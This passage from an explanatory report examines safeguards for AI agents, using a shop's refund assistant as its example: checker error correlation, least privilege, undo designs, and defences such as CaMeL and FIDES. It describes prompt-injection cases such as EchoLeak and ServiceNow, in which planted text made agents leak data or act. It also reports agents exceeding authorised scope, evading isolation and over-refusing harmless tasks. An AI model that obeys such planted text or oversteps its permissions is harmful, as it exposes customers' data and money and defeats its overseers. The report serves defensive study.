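(1 − m − f) · BC / (B + C)

per refund, before subtracting its cost. With the refund's benefit B of $6 and loss C of $200, a checker with GPT-4's error rates would be worth at most 80 cents. A perfect one would be worth $5.83.

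Checks by a model also take time. Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt an earlier system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change. These checks made airline conversations take 74% longer on average, whereas their own fixed rules took only microseconds per decision.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose the shop uses two models as checkers, and each misses 10% of wrong refunds. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they always miss the same refunds, both miss 10% and the second checker is useless. In general,

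share that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they coincide.

Researchers have measured such correlations on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 for ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. It was 0.56 for three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although each was right more than 90% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39.

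If the shop's two checkers had the same correlations, the results would be:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Wrong refunds paid out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 29 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Larger panels are affected too. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information is

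n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This gives about 3.5 for the ten judges of Hossain and colleagues and 2.2 for Kohli's nine. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. However, some of Kohli's questions have no clear answer, and the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreement.

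Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

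Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, but the small ones were wrong about a third of the time. Adding them to a panel made its errors more independent, but its majority vote was no more accurate than that of the best three models.

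None of these studies involved refunds. In the shop, the two models would most likely make the same mistake because they had read the same input, such as the withdrawn policy. The second model should therefore receive the order, the payment and the current policy directly from the shop's records, without the assistant's search results or explanation. The shop can then mix known wrong refunds into the cases the second model checks and count how many get past both models.

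### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. A credential for the assistant might allow refunds of up to $200 on existing payments, but no transfers to other accounts. If the assistant never deletes accounts, its credential should not allow deletion. Read access should be limited too. If the assistant can only look up the logged-in customer's records, it cannot show her someone else's address.

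The executor or a separate service should hold the credential, so that the model never sees it. Patil and colleagues designed GoEX this way. It keeps passwords and access keys in a local store and releases only those a task requires, so an agent sending an email does not get access to the user's bank. It chose them crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service.

Test and live systems should have separate credentials, so that an agent working on test data cannot reach the live database. The token that the PocketOS agent used had no such restriction.

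Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from repeated mistakes. With a limit of 20 automatic refunds a day, the assistant can lose the shop at most $4,000 a day, whatever the cause. If the withdrawn policy would have led it to delete 500 accounts over a weekend, a limit of five deletions a day would reduce the damage from $10 million to $200,000. Such limits have to apply to the total as well as to each action, since an agent could otherwise split one large refund into many small ones.

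A limit doesn't make any single refund more likely to be right, and it can stop legitimate work. After a product recall, for example, the shop might owe 300 refunds in a day. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it in a second benchmark, the average success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The rate stayed at about 75% in telecommunications, where those tasks rarely required a change. An assistant without permission to pay refunds can therefore still answer order questions and open tickets for other requests.

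### Designs that make actions reversible

In research on automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. The shop can use three designs to make its actions closer to reversible.

With delayed execution, the refund waits in a queue for a day before reaching the payment provider, and it is easy to cancel during that time. With soft deletion, the shop marks an account as deleted and hides it, but erases the data only after 30 days. A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as charging a refunded fee again.

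Compensating transactions come from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, which split a long transaction into short ones and give each a compensating step. If a traveller's flight and hotel are booked but the car booking fails, software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

GoEX added undo to language-model agents in 2024. Patil and colleagues argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than a proposal, so a system could act first and let the user confirm or reverse the result. For databases, GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user confirms it, which makes undo reliable but slows other users. It can also have the model write a reverse operation, which scales better but might be wrong. When an action can't be undone, GoEX uses permissions to limit the possible damage. The paper describes a design and open questions,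 and does not measure how often undo worked.

Later systems rely less on the model during recovery. SagaLLM, from 2025, still has a model find the compensating step for each tool. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) leave recovery to ordinary software. RAC records every tool call, and when one fails, it tries again or looks for an alternative. If that doesn't help, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order. It uses the steps supplied by the tools' developers and asks a model only if they have supplied none. Perera and colleagues report that RAC was at least 1.5 times as fast and economical as model-based recovery on complex problems.

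However, RAC has a risky default. If it finds no compensating step for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes a more careful approach, classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

Some information needed to undo an action is lost once the action runs, so each tool in *CoAgent* (2026) has three parts. The first saves what an undo would need, such as a copy of a database; the second carries out the action; and the third can reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

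Restoring an agent to an earlier state also doesn't undo what it has done in the world. The restored agent may have no record of a payment it has already made, and pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

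### How undo changes the threshold

An undo is only useful if someone notices the mistake in time. RAC would not reverse a mistaken refund by itself, because the payment provider reports success. If the shop notices a share d of mistakes in time and reversing one costs K, the expected loss from a wrong action becomes

C′ = dK + (1 − d)C.

The threshold is C′ / (B + C′), as before. For account deletion, with a benefit of $6, a loss of $20,000 and a cost of $50 to restore an account, this gives:

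| Deletion | Expected loss from a mistake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $20,000 | 0.9997 |
| Soft, 90% of mistakes noticed in time | $2,045 | 0.997 |
| Soft, 99% noticed in time | $249.50 | 0.977 |
| Soft, all noticed in time | $50 | 0.893 |

Most of the remaining loss comes from the few mistakes that go unnoticed. Telling the customer that the shop will erase her account in 30 days may therefore reduce the loss more than making the account cheaper to restore.

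Delay can also make automatic refunds worthwhile. Suppose the shop holds refunds for a day, and a nightly comparison with the warehouse records catches 60% of the wrong ones at a cost of $1 each. The expected loss from a wrong refund falls from $200 to $80.60. Waiting annoys customers, so the benefit of a correct refund might fall from $6 to $5. The threshold for refunding automatically then drops from a 97.1% chance of being right to 94.2%. Refunds that are 95% likely to be right now gain the shop an average of 72 cents each instead of losing it $4.30.

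Soft deletion has a drawback that the table leaves out. A customer who asks the shop to erase her data may object if the shop keeps it for another month, and the law may require the shop to erase it sooner.

### Effects that resist undo

Some effects can't be undone. The shop can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, but once the customer has read it, the shop can only send a correction. Disclosing data is worse. If the assistant shows a customer named Daniel Weber the address of another customer with the same name, deleting the message doesn't make him forget it. A system that reviews only write actions would not prevent this, because looking up an address is a read action.

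Payments are only partly reversible, though CoAgent treats them as unrecoverable, along with external emails. The shop can't cancel a mistaken $200 payment once a customer has received it. It can ask her to return the money, which she may have spent, or charge her card again if she agrees. The second transaction leaves both entries on her statement and may lead to a complaint, so she can be worse off even if the shop's books balance.

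For effects like these, C stays high no matter what undo the shop builds. The shop has to prevent them with narrow permissions, a short delay before sending, or a check before the action.

### Software rules or better judgment

Agent developers disagree about how much to rely on software rules and how much on better judgment by models. One argument for better judgment is that models have improved a lot. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke the airline's rules far less often than older ones. A capable model can also handle requests that the rules don't cover. Samani and Atkeson point out that many requirements have no independent check, or only one that is too expensive to run, and that a filter can block only the violations that its own model of the situation predicts. Rules on tool calls also don't prevent harmful or misleading answers.

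Rules can also be too strict. In one of Yu, Kim and Choi's tests, an agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or paid before. It refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. A model with good judgment might have paid it, though trusting account numbers in documents is also risky.

Rules are worth enforcing outside the model even when the model has good judgment. In the same airline tests, GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, and one line of code can ensure that no refund exceeds the original payment. LeanGuard's agents had the policy in their instructions but attempted hundreds of forbidden calls. These were fairly small models, however, and the benefit of enforcement would probably be smaller with the most capable ones.

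Two incidents give further reason not to rely on a model's judgment alone. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Reuters wrote in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both incidents occurred in tests of very capable models, so they don't give a failure rate for a support assistant, but they show that greater capability doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits.

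The evidence does not clearly favour software enforcement either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A software restriction fails if it has a gap, and a more capable agent may be better at finding one.

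Fixed checks and better models suit different parts of a refund. The shop can look up in its database whether the payment exists and how much of it remains, so it gains nothing by leaving those questions to a model's judgment. But no record shows whether a coffee machine was already scratched when the customer unpacked it. A better model may well decide such cases better than any rule the shop could write, and the refund limit still applies if the model gets one wrong.

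## Malicious instructions in retrieved text

The withdrawn membership policy got into the assistant's input by accident. A customer can also put misleading text there on purpose, because the assistant reads her tickets. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a ticket, an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model himself.

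### Instructions and documents in one stream

The harness joins the shop's instructions, the conversation, the retrieved passages and the tool results into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the shop's instructions priority over a retrieved page. But this priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the computation enforces. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security, which says the main weakness is that language models do not separate instructions from other data.

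Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because the shop wants the assistant to follow some of the text it retrieves. The assistant has to obey "Refund the fee if the member cancels within 14 days" when it comes from the shop's policy, but ignore it when a customer has pasted it into a ticket.

Retrieval can also spread an attack. A malicious ticket affects the run that processes it, whereas a poisoned document in the search index can reach every customer whose question matches it. The attacker only needs to add text to something the shop indexes, such as product reviews or a supplier's manual. If the shop indexes resolved tickets so the assistant can reuse earlier solutions, every customer can write to the index.

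Help Net Security describes two demonstrations of malicious instructions in retrieved text. In Morris II, an email containing such instructions entered an email assistant's retrieval database. The assistant then wrote emails that repeated the instructions and included sensitive information. In GeminiJack, the instructions were in ordinary company files and calendar entries. When an employee's search retrieved them, the system sent data to an outside server. Google later separated the two products involved.

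### A ticket read with staff permissions

Suppose the shop's assistant works through the ticket queue at night. It uses a staff login because it has to open the records of any customer who has written in. One ticket contains text written to look like an instruction from the shop. The ticket's author isn't allowed to issue refunds or look at other people's orders, but the assistant is. If the assistant follows the text, the author is in effect using the staff's permissions.

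An assistant with write tools can pay out money or delete an account before anyone reads the ticket. It can also combine two harmless-looking steps, such as looking up another customer's address and then including it in the reply.

Some of the executor's fixed rules still work. The attacker cannot write to the warehouse scans or the payment records, so the executor refuses a refund for an item that was never returned. But the rule that an order must belong to the logged-in customer fails, because only staff are logged in. The shop would have to replace it with a rule that checks the order against the account that filed the ticket. A second model that reads the same ticket may also follow the planted text.

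### Why a confidence score does not help

As with the withdrawn policy, high confidence shows only that an action fits the model's input, and here an attacker wrote part of that input. Suppose the model would assign a probability of 0.02 to calling the refund tool if it were given the ticket without the planted text. If the model treats the planted text as an instruction, that probability may rise to 0.99. Agreement among repeated proposals and the model's stated confidence would probably be just as misleading.

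Calibration doesn't solve this, because it holds only for requests like those the shop has already checked, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. If one ticket in a thousand triggers a wrong refund, the shop can accept the loss as long as customers write such tickets by chance. But an attacker who finds the wording can send it a hundred times, and the shop can then no longer estimate its losses from the 0.1% error rate, although the daily refund limit still caps them.

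### EchoLeak and the ticket demonstrations

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An unauthorised attacker could make Copilot collect private data from its context and send it out over a network, without any action by the user. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), describes the vulnerability as "AI command injection". EchoLeak had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

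Microsoft's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public vulnerability record, classifies EchoLeak as injection, a type of software flaw in which one component passes text to another without neutralising the parts that the second may treat as commands. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June, according to Willison (2025). The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, so EchoLeak was a demonstration, though on a product that companies were already using.

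In a demonstration by the company General Analysis, a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets in a database hosted with Supabase, and one ticket contained planted instructions. The agent's credential bypassed the rules that normally limit which rows each user can read (Willison, 2025), so the agent could fetch private data and write it back into a field that the attacker could see.

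Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported such a leak and that its row-level rules remained fully enforced. This is consistent with Willison's account, because Supabase acknowledged that the agent had used a credential with higher privileges, to which the rules did not apply. The lack of reported leaks offers limited reassurance, because copying a record leaves the original in place and its owner may never notice.

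Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a similar weakness in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support requests. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that in his test, an agent meant only to sort tickets followed a planted instruction. It called on other agents, which had permissions it lacked, to read records and send an email. ServiceNow told him the system was working "as designed". The company updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default.

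In the incident closest to a real attack, a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding extension Amazon Q contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Help Net Security reports that Amazon released a patch within two days, and mentions no resulting damage. The malicious text came with the software itself, not through retrieval. Together, these cases show that planted text can control agents in widely used products, but none includes a documented customer loss.

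### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI uses its successful attacks to make its own models more robust. Training adds no step when the agent runs, but it can only make an injection less likely to succeed. It can also make a model too cautious. In one benchmark built around injections, Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the environment resembled an attack.

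Filters look for malicious instructions before the model reads the text, or check the agent's behaviour afterwards. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier for suspicious text with a second model that audits the agent. According to VentureBeat, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat settings. Anthropic tested its safeguards for browser agents with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

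Supabase tried a simpler version, wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands in them, and also tried classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

*CausalArmor* (2026) points out that filters can delete information the agent needs, and that strong ones often process every tool result, even when nobody is attacking. A filter that removes anything resembling an instruction could, for example, strip a customer's request to send a replacement to a different address. *LivePI* (2026) reports that when a filter was combined with fixed rules on tool calls, no attacks succeeded and there was little effect on a suite of 123 ordinary tasks. But seven of the rules address particular risks in the paper's test environment, so another operator would have to write different ones.

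*NetInjectBench* (2026) notes that attackers have bypassed several published defences by adapting their text to the particular defence. A shop should therefore treat a filter's measured success rate as an estimate for known attacks only.

### Success rates in 2026

The most comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results on Gray Swan's injection benchmark from Anthropic's July system card, the document released with a model. Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covered it in December.

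| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Published in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |
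| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |

The two sets may contain different attacks, so we can't tell from the table whether Opus 5 is safer than Gemini 4 Argon. The gap between these two models and the weakest ones is far too large for a difference in attacks to explain. Kimi and Nemotron are open models, which a shop might choose so it can run the assistant on its own servers.

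The number of attempts matters a great deal. A single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For Opus 5, this gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, somewhat above the measured 2.0%. The difference is clearer for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, while the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The attempts were therefore not independent. In some situations every attempt failed, while in others attacks succeeded easily, much as the steady agent always fails on the same tasks. An attacker who can send many tickets will find the weak situations, and the average over all situations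 is a poor predictor of how often he then succeeds.

Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards. Tests also differ in difficulty. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 3.77%, compared with about 0.05% for direct ones. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. A rate from a system card is therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but a shop cannot use it to predict how many malicious tickets will succeed.

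The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's finding that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is an improvement, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2.3% given the sample size, and Anthropic ran the test in its own software. The article also cites OpenAI's statement in December that the problem might never be fully solved. The two views are compatible, because even if every known attack almost always fails, no one can rule out a new one that works.

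### Separating the plan from the reading

Another approach is to assume that some model will follow the planted text, and to limit what that model can do. Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted text arrives. Software called an interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. Whenever the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. For the shop's ticket queue, the program might look like this:

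```python
ticket  = read_ticket(7731)
wants   = quarantined_model("Does the customer want a refund?", ticket.text)
order   = find_order(ticket.account, ticket.order_number)
if wants == "yes" and warehouse_has(order):
    refund(order.payment, order.amount_paid)
```

The interpreter cannot delete an account, whatever the ticket contains, because the program has no line that deletes one. The planted text can only change the value of `wants`. If the ticket's author lies about wanting a refund, the shop still refunds only items that have arrived in the warehouse.

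The security guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that untrusted text can't add a branch to the program, though it can affect which planned branch the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this remaining influence branch steering. It matters when a branch depends on a claim that no record can confirm, such as that a coffee machine arrived scratched.

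An attacker could also change the data used in the planned steps without changing the steps themselves, for example by replacing an email's recipient address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

CaMeL's guarantee depends on a trustworthy request. It was designed for an agent that serves its own user, but a support assistant's user is a customer, who may be attacking the shop. If the harness passes the customer's ticket to the privileged model as the request, CaMeL does not protect the shop. The request has to come from the shop, for example "process this ticket under the refund policy", and the privileged model then has to write a program that covers every kind of ticket without having read this one.

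### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger drop in task performance when they tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using systems where one agent delegates work to several others. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

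One reason for the loss is that the privileged model has to write the code that handles a tool's result before seeing that result, while an ordinary agent can look at it first. The researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns, and the shop would have to do the same. They used CaMeL without any policies on the tags, so the figures measure only the loss from separating planning from reading, and adding policies could block more tasks.

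To measure security, the researchers adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

AgentDojo's attacks are older and weaker, so they understate CaMeL's value with a newer model. On this benchmark, CaMeL seems to have a considerable downside and almost no benefit for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack here, but on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases.

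All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an example with a database agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator that directs them. When asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, the orchestrator had the database agent fetch the records, put the summary into a message and gave it to the notification agent as an instruction. This made text planted in the database part of a trusted request. The notification agent's privileged model read that text and added an email to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

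The shop would have the same problem if it replaced its accounts team with a second agent. The assistant writes a ticket summary partly in the customer's words, and the second agent would treat that summary as an instruction from the assistant.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. It lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

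### Tracking where each argument came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels all the data in it. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Whenever the software combines data, it combines the labels too. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If Anna and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

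The agent's context also has a label. Once an untrusted ticket enters the context, the label changes to untrusted, and the software blocks consequential tool calls from then on. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. A quarantined model can answer questions about the hidden text. The developer can let the main model see an answer that is restricted to yes or no, or to a fixed list of tasks, because a single yes is unlikely to carry an instruction.

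Stricter policies can check the arguments of a call. For a refund, the shop could require the payment number and the amount to come from its own payment records, and allow text from the ticket only in the reason field. The planted text then can't change who gets the money or how much.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. With policy checks, no attack succeeded. (AgentDojo's software still counted a few successes, but the researchers examined them and found, for example, calls that the policy had already blocked.) The checks were expensive in completed tasks:

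| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent is under the same checks. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. A better model reduces the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 41% with the weaker model. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less.

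Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Even a better model cannot complete these tasks while the file remains untrusted.

The checks also depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a shop has to label its fields without knowing the attacks in advance. If it labels product reviews as trusted because they come from its own database, the checks will let planted text through. Even a correct label only records where a text came from, so an action based on the withdrawn membership policy would pass because the shop wrote that policy itself. An attacker can still falsify the content of a result, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty summary, as long as the action itself is permitted.

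### Denying one agent the full combination

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak and the Supabase demonstration both had all three, and in the Supabase demonstration the data left through the ticket itself. If an agent lacks any one of the three, planted text cannot make it steal data, however good the attack is, provided that the developer has found every way to send data out.

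The rule addresses data theft, so a shop with write tools needs a broader version. An agent that reads tickets and can delete accounts is dangerous even if it can't access private data or send anything. The shop should treat every write action as an outward action.

The shop could divide the work between two agents. The first reads the ticket and fills in a form with an order number and a category from a fixed list. It has no write tools and no access to other customers' records. The second receives the form but never sees the ticket's text. It looks up the order and can issue a refund under the fixed rules. The form must not have a free-text field, because planted instructions could reach the second agent through it, as they did in the orchestrator example. The first agent's credential follows the principle of least privilege, but in setting it, the shop considers what the agent reads as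 well as what its task requires.

Supabase recommends a stricter separation, in which an agent is never connected to live data. That suits developers building software, but a support assistant is of little use if it can't access real orders.

Nobody has measured how many fewer tasks the shop's system would complete with the two-agent design. In tests by Costa and colleagues, the ordinary agent with checks follows a rule close to the one underlying that design, since it may not take consequential actions after reading untrusted text. It completed 42% of the tasks instead of 84%. The researchers classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones in which the next step depends on what the agent has read. A fixed form works for such a task only if its designer has foreseen every possible next step.

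In the shop example, a request to return an unopened coffee machine fits the form, but a long complaint about a machine that arrived scratched, with an unusual proposal for a settlement, does not. The first agent can pass the complaint to an employee, who decides on the refund. Costello thinks that keeping a person in the loop is the only real fix for the weakness he found in ServiceNow, although he concedes that it would undercut the automation customers buy the product for.

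## Human approval and the gradual move to automatic action

The employee who receives the complaint about the scratched coffee machine has to read it and decide for herself. In most approvals, though, the assistant has already prepared a refund, and she only has to click a button. How much that click protects the shop depends on what the screen shows her, how much time she has and how many requests she has already approved that day.

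### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the assistant proposes the member's refund under the withdrawn policy, and the request reads "Refund $200 to customer C20418?" The request is accurate, but the employee can't tell from it that the shop doesn't owe the money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this as a new problem that agents add to human oversight, because the facts a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the action. It recommends aids that make a conclusion easier to verify over aids that only state it.

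| What she needs | Request that is hard to judge | Request she can check |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | "Refund customer" | Refunds on this payment go from $0 to $200, and the membership goes from paid to repaid |
| The evidence | "Policy check passed" | The rule in force today, next to the date the member joined and the benefits she has used |
| The way back | Nothing | The shop can cancel until 9 a.m. tomorrow, and afterwards only with the customer's help |
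| The choices | Approve or reject | Approve, reject, change the amount or ask the customer |

A dry run can supply the first row. Without one, approvers often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work on users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves any code hidden in the script.

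Few approval prompts tell the user whether an action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that vendors add this information. Many products also offer only "allow" and "deny", which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls the minimal interface. If an agent proposes paying a different amount, an employee who thinks the shop owes $120 can only approve the wrong amount or reject the payment.

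The executor must run exactly what the reviewer approved. If the agent can change the amount or the customer after she clicks, her approval does not safeguard against a wrong action. The harness can store the approved call and block any other, and it can cancel the approval if the order changes in the meantime.

### More than eight hours a day

If an employee reviews each action for 30 seconds, 1,000 actions a day take eight hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a full working day even without breaks or difficult cases. Thirty seconds is also a short time to compare a policy, an order and a payment. The $2 review in the threshold calculation buys four minutes from an employee who costs $30 an hour. At four minutes each, 1,000 actions take about 67 hours, which is more than a day's work for eight people.

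Reviewing an assistant's actions gets duller as the assistant improves. If 99% of the actions are right, an employee who spends 30 seconds on each sees one wrong action every 50 minutes on average.

The shop can reduce the load by requiring approval for fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules first block dangerous actions, then approve low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. Developers sort the actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. In the shop, the rules would approve tickets at once, block a refund larger than the original payment, and send a claim about a scratched machine to an employee.

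People who write their own permission rules often leave the decision until the agent asks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for an agent and then supervised it through a simulated day. They wanted none of the actions involving private data, but 23 of the 35 told the agent to ask each time, and only ten told it never to take such actions. Under these rules, the agents carried out 148 unwanted actions, 133 of which the participants had approved when asked.

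### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The classic definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of error. An employee makes an error of commission if she approves a refund because the assistant proposed it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a parcel in transit because the assistant gave no warning.

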